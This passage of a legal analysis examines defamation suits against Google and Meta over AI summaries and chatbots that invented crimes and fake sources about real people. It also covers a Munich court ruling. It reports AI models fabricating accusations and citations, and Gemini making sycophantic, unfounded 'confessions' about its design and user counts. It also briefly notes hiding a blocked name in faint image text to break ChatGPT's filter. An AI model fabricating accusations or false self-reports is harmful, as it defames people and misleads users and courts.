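Each summary linked to a Wikipedia page that, according to Keene, contained none of these false statements. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that one summary included the words "according to Wikipedia". Hall is serving a life sentence in a federal prison at Butner, and the model seems to have attributed that sentence to Keene, who informed on him. Any accurate article about Keene has to mention both men, which may be how the model produced a false summary from a good source.

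Keene complained to Google on May 27 and May 31, and again after June 27. He says Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. Those complaints will matter when he tries to prove actual malice, which he must do as a limited public figure.

Keene's relatives, friends and acquaintances saw the first two summaries in the table. That satisfies the publication requirement, but they presumably knew he wasn't in prison, so their testimony would be weak evidence of any damage. Walters's case had the same weakness. It did not matter at this stage of Keene's case, because Durkin was deciding how an ordinary reader would understand the words, not whether Keene's family believed them. In discovery, Keene can ask Google how many other people ran the same searches.

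### The disclaimer

Google says that every AI Overview carries a notice that it "may include mistakes". Google argued that the summaries are therefore only "starting points", not statements of fact. Law360 (2026) reports that Google repeated the argument in a brief that January, telling the judge that ordinary users would not believe the summaries conveyed facts.

Durkin did not decide whether such a notice could defeat a claim. Neither the complaint nor its exhibits contained the notice, and Keene said his lawyer's test searches had shown no disclaimer. Whether the notice appeared with the summaries is a factual dispute, so Durkin analysed them as if they had carried no warning. Google can raise the point again once it has evidence of what users saw.

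Both sides may be describing the product correctly. Google displays only the beginning of a long summary until the user clicks "Show more". Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, had to program their software to click that button to collect the full text. If the notice comes at the end of the full text, a user who reads only the opening lines won't see it. The useful evidence would then be what people who searched for Keene saw on their screens, which might have been very little on a phone.

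Even a visible notice might not protect Google. Xu and colleagues quote Google as saying publicly that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", which makes it awkward for the company to argue that nobody would take the summaries as fact. Volokh has also argued on Reason that words can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. This seems right, because someone who thinks the summary has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong still thinks Keene is probably a murderer.

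### Whether a correct link cures a false summary

Google also argued that users could easily discover the error from the linked Wikipedia article or the other search results. Durkin replied that the cases Google cited did not establish that "merely linking to a source with correct information vitiates defamation". He thought the link made the summary more believable. A citation suggests that the summary accurately reports its source, so readers have less reason to open the source and find the contradiction.

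Courts have faced a similar problem with newspaper headlines. In *Kaelin v. Globe Communications* (1998), a tabloid ran the front-page headline "COPS THINK KATO DID IT!" about Kato Kaelin, a house guest of O. J. Simpson, shortly after Simpson was acquitted of two murders. A smaller line and an article on page 17 indicated that police suspected Kaelin of perjury. The Ninth Circuit let his claim go to a jury because a reader might think the headline referred to the murders, and the article did not necessarily correct that impression.

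English law is more favourable to the publisher. In *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995), a Sunday paper printed pictures of two soap-opera actors' faces on the bodies of pornographic models. The accompanying article explained that the makers of a computer game had created the images without the actors' consent. The House of Lords rejected the actors' claim because the law assumes that an ordinary reader reads the whole article, even though some readers would have looked only at the pictures and headline.

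Both newspapers had printed the correct information themselves, in the same issue, while Google relies on an article that volunteers wrote for another website. Treating that article as part of Google's summary would extend the English rule considerably, although Google could argue that its link is easier to reach than page 17 of a tabloid. The American approach also seems more realistic here, because people read search summaries to avoid reading the pages they summarize.

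### How often readers open the sources

Durkin expected that "many ordinary users" would not do further research unless they had a reason to question the summary. Studies of browsing habits support him.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used data from 900 American adults who had installed software that recorded their web browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, two months before the first summaries about Keene. Pew ran the searches again in April and found that 12,593 produced an AI summary. It then looked at the next page each person had visited.

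| What the user did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The other users searched again or went to a site that was not among the results.

People may see AI summaries mostly on searches where they wouldn't have clicked anything anyway, such as simple factual questions. Researchers at the same organisation later tested for this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), using a statistical model that accounted for the length and form of the query and each person's usual habits. The differences remained, but the researchers warn that such data cannot prove that the summaries caused them. They also note that a phone may show no sources until the user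 clicks "Show more".

A randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen provides better evidence of cause. According to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), it involved 1,000 users over two weeks and found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* itself examines Wikipedia, the site that the summaries about Keene cited, by comparing the English edition with the German and French ones. Most readers of the German and French editions were in countries where Google had not yet made the summaries standard. Xu and colleagues give the paper's result as a fall of about 15% in traffic to English articles.

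These studies measure clicks, so they don't show whether readers believed the summaries. Some of the people who didn't click may have ignored the summary, and even without one, users opened a search result on only 15% of pages. Panel members may also have seen a different summary from the one the researchers collected weeks later. But Google's argument depends on readers checking, and in the Pew data only about one visit in a hundred led to a cited source. Someone casually looking up a television figure's net worth is probably no more likely than average to check.

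Readers who do check will sometimes find that the source doesn't support the summary. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and divided the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For most of these, the page text that the researchers could retrieve didn't address the point, so the claim could still be true. The rest, 4.1% of all claims, contradicted or conflicted with the source. If the Wikipedia article reported that Keene had been freed, the error he alleges is of this more serious kind. Summaries followed credible sources about as faithfully as less credible ones, so a link to a reputable site is weak evidence that the sentence above it is right.

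### Search users and chatbot users

Google's best precedent was *Walters*, but Durkin found the situation "wholly distinct" because the journalist in that case had deliberately chosen a chatbot and had many signs that its answers were unreliable. He contrasted someone who asks a language model to "generate work product" with someone running "a basic Google search". He also quoted Google's own description of search as a way to connect users with "relevant and reliable information".

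Google has drawn much the same distinction in a document explaining how AI Overviews work. It calls them "a different experience than interacting with an LLM-based chatbot" and says they are designed for traditional search tasks such as finding good results. That is hard to reconcile with the argument that readers should be as suspicious of AI Overviews as they are of chatbots.

Durkin's reasoning is persuasive about the journalist but less so about chatbots in general. "Work product" describes a cover letter or computer code well, but many people ask chatbots the same short factual questions they would type into Google. Many chatbots now also search the web and cite sources. A user who asks one whether Keene is alive and gets a confident answer with a link has had fewer warning signs than the journalist in *Walters*, and is in much the same position as Google's users. The ruling is easier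 to defend if it depends on the warning signs a reader had rather than on whether the company calls its product a search engine or a chatbot.

One real difference between the products seems to be that people choose to open a chatbot, whereas an AI Overview appears by default. Xu and colleagues suggest that many readers may not realise a machine wrote the overview, but they did not test this. Google could try to disprove it with a survey showing that, by 2025, ordinary users recognised the summaries as AI-generated and knew they contained mistakes.

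### The surviving statements

Durkin allowed Keene to sue over the three summaries that said he was in prison for life, but not over the one about drug trafficking. The likely reason is that that summary was substantially true, since Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy. American courts have generally held that expunging a conviction does not make it false to say that it happened. In *G.D. v. Kenny* (2011), the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected a defamation claim over campaign flyers that mentioned a political aide's expunged drug conviction.

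Keene still has to prove the three remaining claims, including that Google displayed the summaries as alleged and was sufficiently at fault. Neither of Durkin's rulings binds other courts, but his ruling on the link is more useful to later claimants than his ruling on the disclaimer, because it did not depend on a missing exhibit.

Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, a small news site, the new complaint leaves out the dismissed exhibit and adds four statements from 2026. On June 15, about a year after Keene first complained, an AI Overview allegedly repeated the statement about a life sentence in Butner. Another, on July 8, called him a "successful drug/gun dealer". The last two appeared on September 27 and 28, two weeks after Durkin's ruling. One called Keene a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and the other said he had been sentenced to ten years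 for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy".

Keene says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin. But parts of Google's new descriptions of him are close to the truth, and Google will probably argue that "kingpin" is just an exaggerated word for a convicted drug dealer. The references to guns are more promising for Keene because they involve a different crime. None of the new descriptions is as damaging as being called a triple murderer.

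Keene's amended complaint is inconsistent about damages. He seeks at least $2,500,000 on the first page, but at least "$250.000.000", with full stops instead of commas, in a later paragraph and the final request. If that means $250 million, it is a hundred times the first figure. The inconsistency should not affect the outcome much, because federal rules generally let a court award what a claimant has proved, whatever figure the complaint gives. Keene is suing for defamation *per se*, the category for which Illinois law presumes harm. If he proves actual malice, a jury could therefore award damages even though the relatives who saw the summaries never believed them.

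Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day. Both sides had earlier told the judge that a trial would take about a week, according to Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025).

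## Starbuck v. Google: warnings to the company and proof of what it knew

Keene complained to Google three times about its summaries, and no court has yet decided what those complaints prove. In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams considered a longer series of warnings in a defamation suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for social media campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. Starbuck alleges that he and his lawyers repeatedly told Google that its chatbots were inventing damaging stories about him, and that the chatbots kept doing it. Both sides treated him as a public figure for the purposes of Google's motion to dismiss, so he must eventually prove actual malice. Adams let the case continue, but mainly because Delaware's standard for pleading a claim is very low.

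### From Bard to Gemma

Starbuck (2025), in his complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, alleges this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 13, 2023 | Starbuck posts on X about false statements by Google's Bard chatbot, tagging the company, its chief executive Sundar Pichai and its scientist Jeff Dean. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee, contacts him, and he emails her the details. |
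| February 8, 2024 | Google combines Bard with its newer Gemini. |
| February 22, 2024 | Starbuck posts again, tagging Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, a senior director for Bard. Krawczyk starts following him on X. |
| February 24, 2024 | Sonnenberg emails that she tried to help and has resigned. |
| July 31 and August 12, 2025 | Starbuck's lawyers write to Google, whose legal support team confirms receipt. |
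| August 14 to October 17, 2025 | Google's models produce the 22 statements over which he is suing. |
| October 22, 2025 | Starbuck sues, seeking more than $15 million plus punitive damages. |

In 2023, Bard described Starbuck as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer, cited articles that did not exist, and produced arguments for executing Starbuck. Sonnenberg tested Bard early and knew two of its engineers. She did not explain in her last email why she was resigning.

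Starbuck's claim covers only the 22 later statements, not anything that Bard produced. Among other things, the statements accuse him of raping a minor, stalking several women, joining the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and shooting a man in the leg over a parking space. Google does not contend that any of them is true. The models often cited invented sources, including a *Wall Street Journal* article under a real reporter's name. Seventeen of the 22 statements date from the fifteen days after the second letter.

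A Google spokesperson told reporters that most of the allegations concerned Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. Claims Journal (2026) also describes the ruling as being about Bard. Those descriptions don't fit the 22 statements, which all date from 2025. Most of the August ones came from Gemma, a family of relatively small models that Google lets developers download.

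The spokesperson also said that a "creative" user can prompt a chatbot to produce misleading output. This may be a better point, because Starbuck seldom identifies who typed the prompts. In one prompt, the user asked how many victims he had, which sounds more like someone gathering evidence than a stranger looking him up.

### Who read the statements

Google argued that Starbuck had not shown publication because he had not identified who received the statements or how. He had described two people without naming them. In 2025 a woman whose mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes asked him whether it was true that "all those women" had accused him. A member of the group had found a biography generated by Google's AI. Another time, a stranger told Starbuck he believed Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot, based on what he had read on Google's AI.

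These two would make better witnesses than Keene's relatives or the journalist in *Walters*, because both seem to have taken the accusations seriously. But Starbuck has not said when in 2025 they read them. If the mothers' group saw the biography in the spring, it was not one of the 22 statements and it predated the lawyers' letters. Adams declined to assume against Starbuck that the timing was this early, and held that a complaint need not name the readers. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that both people would eventually have to give their names and testify.

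The other evidence that people had read the statements was a Gemini-generated statement that it had delivered falsehoods about Starbuck to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users". Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a program that, by his own account, routinely produced false information about him. Adams replied that she only had to ask whether the allegation was possible. She reasoned that Google's software might track its users and might have counted them correctly, in which case at least some of those people had presumably received the 22 statements.

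This is probably the weakest step in her opinion. Starbuck alleged nothing connecting the figure to the statements in his claim. A chatbot normally has no access to other users' conversations unless the company gives it those records, and a seven-digit number after the word "approximately" looks like an invented statistic. Google's logs would be much better evidence.

Adams also cited the rule that courts presume somebody read an article published in a newspaper or magazine. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because each answer goes to one user, who may be the claimant himself. But her main point about procedure is reasonable, since Google has the records and a claimant can't get them before discovery.

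The judge did not require Starbuck to allege that readers believed the statements. Under Delaware law, it is enough that a reader would understand the words as defamatory. This removes one obstacle Walters faced in Georgia.

### Whose knowledge counts

Actual malice concerns what the defendant knew, and a company knows things only through the people who work for it. In *Sullivan*, the *New York Times* had news stories in its files that contradicted the advertisement it published. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove the newspaper knew of the errors, because the knowledge had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. Delaware's highest court repeated the rule in *Page v. Oath* (2022). By the same reasoning, Starbuck could not prove actual malice just by showing that Google's search index contained the truth about him.

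The rule suits a newspaper, where an editor decides to print a story, but nobody at Google decided to publish an account of Starbuck shooting a man. The people responsible might be the engineers who trained the model, the staff who maintain its filters, or the lawyers who handle complaints. RonNell Andersen Jones, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the Columbia Journalism Review that courts will surely find a way to impose liability for AI-generated libel. She thinks the difficulty is in shifting the legal focus to the mental state of the people who create the AI.

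Google argued that notice to its legal department did not count as notice to the people responsible for the outputs. Adams answered that building and managing such tools is "certainly a team effort", and she would not assume, without evidence, that the legal department had no part in policing the outputs. Starbuck will still have to find a responsible person who knew.

The two lawyers' letters are Starbuck's best evidence, though neither side gave the judge a copy. Adams thought it possible that the letters identified the same 22 accusations and reached people who could have acted but didn't. That is hard to believe for some of the accusations. The statement about the parking-lot shooting is dated October 17, two months after the second letter, and the model may not have generated that accusation any earlier. The Capitol riot accusation is more promising for Starbuck because it appears in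 four of the listed statements, and a letter written in August could easily have mentioned it.

If the letters warned only that Google's models kept inventing crimes about Starbuck, the court will have to decide whether such a warning can show recklessness about a later accusation. *Walters* left that question open. Nobody had complained to OpenAI before that suit, so it knew only that ChatGPT sometimes made mistakes, whereas Google may have known that its models were especially unreliable about Starbuck. Recklessness usually requires that the publisher had serious doubts about the statement itself. But if Google employees knew that the models' accusations of crime against Starbuck were nearly always invented, and left the models running unchanged, a jury could reasonably find them reckless about the next one.

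The posts on X are weaker evidence because they concerned different statements by an older model. Adams still considered them, since Google had merged Bard with Gemini and the two might have the same defect. She also counted the invented sources as evidence, because courts have treated a fabricated story as a sign of actual malice. That inference makes sense for a reporter, who knows when he has made up a source, but a model's fake citation isn't evidence of what any employee knew.

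### The chatbot's account of its own design

The most unusual evidence in the case is a series of statements that Gemini generated about itself. One described the falsehoods about Starbuck as "a deliberate, engineered bias designed to damage the reputation" of people Google's executives disagree with politically. Another described Google's motive as silencing a critic of its "censorship policies".

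Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced these answers. Adams thought it possible that Gemini could examine its own programming and accurately report that Google had built it to defame people like Starbuck. She called this theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery. If it were true, Google would have acted deliberately, not just recklessly.

Volokh disagrees in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). He calls the chatbot's supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubts that they are evidence of the facts at all. A party's own words can normally be used against it in court, as can an employee's words about their job, but a chatbot is not an employee. Because hearsay rules define the maker of a statement as a person, they may not exclude a chatbot's output, but the court still needs a reason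 to think that the process behind it is reliable.

Starbuck's own account gives a reason to doubt what the chatbots said about Google. When he asked Bard in 2023 whether it had ever lied about him, it replied that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised. According to Starbuck, Google had done neither. Gemini's output also said that it had tried to flag the problem to Google, although consumer chatbots ordinarily have no way to file a report with their developers.

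A further reason is that a chatbot accused of spreading lies may admit to it whether or not it has done so. In a 2023 study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants factual questions and then challenged their answers, including correct ones. The assistants often apologised for mistakes they had not made, and one of them, Claude 1.3, did so on 98% of the questions.

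Models also give unreliable explanations of how they reach their answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct answer was always "A". This pushed the models towards "A" on new questions, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added two numbers. The model estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

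However, some evidence suggests that models can sometimes describe themselves accurately. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, even though the examples never used words such as "risk". In another Anthropic study that year, researchers planted concepts directly in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model correctly reported the planted concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, and Adams was right that nobody fully understands what these systems can report about themselves.

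A model that could describe its own tendencies could not necessarily explain their cause. If Google had trained Gemini to disparage conservatives, Gemini might be able to describe that behaviour. But hostile articles in the training text could produce the same behaviour, and Gemini's description could not show whether an executive had intended it. Only emails, training instructions and testimony could prove that intent. The number of users would also have to come from Google's records.

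Outside researchers can test the claim of bias without relying on the model's statements about its own bias. They could ask the same neutral questions many times, in new conversations, about Starbuck and about similarly famous activists across the political spectrum, and count the invented crimes. Starbuck offers one comparison: Bard produced arguments for executing him but refused a request to argue that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, should be put to death. That is better evidence than the model's statements about itself, but it is a single pair of examples, and Bard had already falsely described Starbuck as an extremist before it produced the arguments against him. If Google's models turn out to invent crimes about left-wing activists at the same rate, the theory of deliberate bias will have little support, although the warnings could still support a finding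 of recklessness.

### Fear as an injury

Starbuck sued for defamation *per se*, which in Delaware does not require proof of specific financial loss. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, should apply instead. Tennessee's supreme court abolished presumed damages in 1978, so a claimant there must show actual injury. Google said Starbuck had not identified anyone who had stopped dealing with him or any other specific harm to his reputation.

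Adams found that Starbuck had alleged enough even under Tennessee law. The same court held in 2001 that a claimant doesn't need to show lost money, because evidence of humiliation or emotional distress is sufficient. Starbuck said he wondered whether strangers in the park secretly thought he was a monster, and whether someone would attack his wife and children. He also said the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another conservative commentator, in September 2025 had made these fears worse. Because the complaint met both states' requirements, Adams did not have to choose between their laws.

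This injury will be harder to prove than to allege, because Starbuck will need to separate the distress that Google caused from the distress of being a controversial public figure. He acknowledges that he faced credible threats because of his activism "even without Google's defamation", and the FBI was already investigating several. He had also had a similar dispute with Meta over some of the same accusations.

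### Possible, not probable

The ruling depends heavily on Starbuck having sued in Delaware state court, where a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is reasonably conceivable, and the judge gives weight even to vague allegations. Federal courts apply a higher standard, requiring a claim to be plausible. A description of the Hoover Institution discussion with Volokh calls Delaware's pleading rules "unusually permissive".

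Adams took her list of circumstances that can suggest actual malice, such as a fabricated story or a refusal to correct a known error, from *Biro v. Condé Nast*. In that case, a federal court in New York dismissed the public-figure claim because the claimant had not plausibly alleged actual malice, and the appeals court agreed. If Starbuck had described what the lawyers' letters said, a federal judge might well have let him proceed on them. The judge would probably have given very little weight to the chatbot's confession and its count of users.

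Google also argued that Starbuck had to allege actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Adams corrected this, because that standard applies to proof after discovery, when both sides have exchanged evidence. Google can still ask for summary judgment at that stage, and the questions Adams left open will be much harder for Starbuck then.

Adams also left open the most basic question, whether an AI output "can be defamatory". Google assumed for this motion only that it can, and she accepted the assumption without expressing a view. Google can therefore still argue that a chatbot's answer is not a statement by the company. This makes her opinion weak authority for holding AI companies liable for defamation. It is more useful to claimants who have warned a company, because she treated such warnings as relevant to what the company's employees knew.

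### Liability after notice

Volokh has argued since 2023 that an AI company should risk liability for knowing falsehood once it has been warned about a false statement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* gives the example of R.R., a man about whom ChatGPT invented a federal guilty plea and newspaper quotations. OpenAI was very unlikely to have known about this when it designed the model. But if R.R. complains, an employee can search news archives and court records and see that the plea and the quotations don't exist.

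From then on, Volokh argues, the company has to take reasonable steps to stop the accusation from reappearing. Without changing the model, it could keep a list of statements it knows to be false and check each answer against that list before the user sees the answer. The company would be acting with knowledge or recklessness if it did nothing and the accusation came back, but it would not be liable for knowing defamation if it took reasonable steps and some versions still got through.

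He supports this with *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper whose staff had not listened to tapes that could have disproved its story. He also thinks a company that generates the text should have at least as much responsibility after a warning as a bookshop does. In the abstract of his published article, which is part of the same project as his series at Reason, he presents the conclusion as tentative.

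The main objection is that companies would remove too much. The court in *Zeran* worried that an online service receiving thousands of complaints would find it safer to delete posts than to investigate them. An AI company has even less reason to resist a complaint, because there is no author who might object, as there is when a service deletes a post. A politician who really had been convicted of a crime could write to every AI company calling the conviction a hallucination, and some companies would probably stop their chatbots from mentioning it.

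Volokh partly meets this objection by limiting the duty. If a credible source made the accusation and its subject disputes it, he would not require the AI company to investigate who is right. The duty would apply when the model attributes words to an article that doesn't contain them, or describes a prosecution that has no record. An employee can usually check such claims quickly. The 22 statements Starbuck challenges seem to be of this kind, since he says that the supporting articles and court records do not exist.

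The greater difficulty for Starbuck is that the accusations kept changing. A filter that blocked the claim about the Capitol would not have blocked the one about the parking-lot shooting. To protect him reliably, Google would have needed a broader rule, such as blocking any accusation of crime against him unless the software had found a real source for it.

### Meta's attempt to fix the problem

Starbuck had already warned Meta about a false statement by its chatbot. In August 2024, while he was campaigning against Harley-Davidson's diversity policies, a Harley-Davidson dealership posted a screenshot in which the chatbot falsely placed him at the Capitol riot. *Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Starbuck, 2025) describes how the company responded. His lawyer sent Meta a letter the same day, August 5, and three days later a lawyer for Meta replied that an investigation was under way. On August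 9, an email from Facebook's support address advised Starbuck's lawyer to contact "the party responsible for posting the content", as if another user had written it. The chatbot was still repeating the accusation around August 12.

Meta later removed Starbuck's name from the chatbot's written answers. In April 2025, he learned that a new voice feature was telling users he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct over the riot and suggesting that the authorities should consider taking away his children. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reports that Starbuck told his followers about another gap in the removal. Meta's products still displayed news stories that named him, and users could then ask the chatbot for more information.

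Starbuck sued Meta on April 29, 2025, for more than $5 million. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and admitted that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem". Kaplan made this statement only after the suit had begun, but Starbuck has no similar statement from a responsible person at Google.

Starbuck's case against Meta settled in August 2025. Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on preventing bias in its AI, Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. A joint statement quoted in Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* credited Meta with "tremendous strides" in accuracy and promised further work on hallucinations. Meta did not disclose whether it had paid him, according to Attitude, which also reported widespread criticism of the arrangement from LGBTQ+ groups. Because the case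 settled, no court decided whether removing a name is a sufficient response to a warning.

### Name filters and corrections

OpenAI had used a similar filter. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating its accusations against them, but it also blocked every true statement about them and anyone else with the same name. ChatGPT could not finish summarising a document that mentioned them. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that someone could interrupt a conversation by hiding a blocked name in faint text inside an image.

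The list also contained a mistake. ChatGPT refused to write "David Mayer", a common name, and people speculated for days about who had asked for its removal. OpenAI restored the name and said one of its tools had flagged it in error. A company that checked only for complaints about false statements would have missed this error, because nobody had been defamed.

Changing the model itself is more precise in principle. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a small part of a language model so that it treated the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. But in 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues showed that such edits often don't carry over to facts that follow from the changed one, and Vaidehi Patil and colleagues recovered supposedly deleted facts from edited models 38% of the time. These models were small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to Gemini. Editing also assumes that the model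 has stored a particular false fact, but Google's models gave a different account of Starbuck's supposed crimes almost every time.

The Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests why people like Starbuck may be especially vulnerable. By default, the model declined to answer questions about unfamiliar people, but a familiar name could switch off that default even when the model had little information about the person. If other models work similarly, correcting what a model generates about one complainant won't protect other moderately famous people. Developers could instead train the model to decline more often, or have the software search for sources and withhold any accusation that none of them supports. Starbuck alleges that rival chatbots already check public sources and refused to repeat what Google's models had generated about him. If he can prove that, Google will find it hard to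 argue that it could have done nothing about the problem.

In a related case in October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her, and within days Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said it had never intended Gemma for factual questions from the public. Courts generally do not admit a later precaution as proof of fault, but they may admit it to show that the precaution was feasible. Developers could still use Gemma in their own software, and a filter on Google's website cannot affect copies they have already downloaded.

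James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Parvini that preventing hallucinations is "an honestly difficult problem". A sensible rule on notice would therefore ask what the company tried and how well it worked, not whether it prevented every repetition. Blocking a name might be adequate for the few days it takes to investigate, but it seems a poor permanent solution for someone like Starbuck, a public campaigner who had asked both companies to correct the record about him, not to block his name.

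## The Munich publishers v. Google: generated summaries as the search engine's own statements

A German court can order a company to stop repeating a false statement without deciding what anyone at the company knew, so the claimant does not have to prove fault, the hardest part of the American cases. Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice, and Walters lost partly because he had no evidence of negligence. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop linking two publishing companies to scams in its AI Overviews, four months after the summaries had appeared. The order is preliminary and awards no damages, but the judges explained at length why they regarded a generated summary as the search engine's own statement. No American court is known to have decided whether AI Overviews are Google's own statements.

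### The searches and the warning letter

The claimants are a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes mainly books and magazines on technology and history. The parent company has twelve imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026) (LG stands for *Landgericht*, a regional court), Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to the shop's name.

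On January 20, 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began, in English translation, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices" (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). The summary, which misspelled GeraMond, connected the publishers with two other companies and with "subscription traps", in which people sign up for a paid subscription without realising it. The full text, which LG München I reproduces as a screenshot, also stated that the firm ignored letters, failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for, and used different names to make itself harder to identify. It ended by advising consumers, among other things, to refuse to pay unjustified demands and to be extremely careful.

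A second search on January 26 produced different text and a new accusation, that people were being billed for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls many of them could not remember. Both summaries cited an article in which a law firm warned about another business. The article did not mention the publishers, so Google's model had apparently merged separate companies, much as Bing had merged the two Battles.

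On February 2, the publishers' lawyer wrote to Google demanding that it stop and sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements came back, which is the usual first step in a German dispute of this kind. The lawyer also emailed the complaint. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyer to an online form, which the lawyer filled in. On February 10, the search still returned a similar summary. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

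By the time of the judgment, the summaries had changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to machine learning and argued that there was nothing left to prohibit.

### Direct and indirect interferers

The publishers relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which was written to let owners stop interference with their property. Courts have long applied it to reputation too. Companies have a weaker version of the personality right that protects individuals, covering their standing as businesses and employers. Whoever infringes this right is an interferer (*Störer*), and the court can order an interferer to stop even if it was not at fault, though damages do require fault.

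A direct interferer infringes the right by its own act, while an indirect interferer willingly contributes to someone else's infringement that it had the legal power to prevent. If a customer posts a false review of a restaurant, for example, the customer is the direct interferer and the review site is usually an indirect one. The restaurant can get an order against the customer immediately. To get one against the site, it must show that the site breached a duty to check, which normally begins only when somebody complains.

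A website can also become liable for other people's words by making them its own. Courts ask whether a reasonable average user would conclude that the site had accepted responsibility for the content, and they are supposed to be cautious about finding that it had. The Munich case depended almost entirely on which kind of interferer Google was.

### Autocomplete and search results

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on autocomplete in 2013. The founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics had found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "fraud". The court held that these were Google's own suggestions, because its software processed users' searches and formed the combinations. But Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, and became responsible only after learning that one might infringe someone's rights.

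In 2018 the same court gave ordinary search results more protection. Two people wanted Google to stop listing pages on which forum users had insulted them. The court reasoned that nobody could use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that search engines' existence would be threatened if they had to check every page. A search company has no contact with the people who write the pages, so it can't easily investigate who is right. It has to act only when a specific complaint alerts it to an infringement that is obvious at first glance.

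Google relied on the 2018 rule in its defence. It said it had only displayed other people's information in response to a search, and that the publishers' complaint had revealed no obvious violation, since Google couldn't know whether they had ties to the other companies. That argument might well have succeeded under the older cases.

### Why the summary was Google's own

The judges first looked at the summary's text. Unlike a list of links, it opened by answering "Yes" to a search that was not phrased as a question, sorted the accusations under headings that appeared in none of the sources, and gave instructions to readers. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

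Taken alone, this reason would apply even to an entirely faithful summary of a newspaper report, which also uses new words and a new order. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the intellectual property firm Grünecker, questions whether putting information into natural language should be enough to make it the provider's own, given that search engines have always ranked and organised information automatically.

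But the court put most weight on the fact that none of the links beside the summaries connected the publishers with the two companies or alleged that they kept changing names. Since these accusations had no other author, they could hardly have been anyone's statements but Google's.

The court was also concerned about remedies because the statements had no other author. The publishers could not sue the law firm, which had written nothing about them. If Google had to remove only obvious infringements, they would often have had no remedy against Google either, because a false business connection is not obviously false until somebody investigates it. This argument is good for invented statements and merged identities, but weaker for a faithful summary of a false report, whose subject can at least sue the original author.

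The judgment also covers accusations drawn from sources on the web. Google had found customer reviews complaining about undelivered subscriptions and poor service, and some of the accusations may have come from reviews like these. The court held that Google had adopted those accusations as its own by writing statements that did not appear word for word in the reviews. A provider in Germany therefore can't assume that it is safe from liability just because a source on the web supports its summary.

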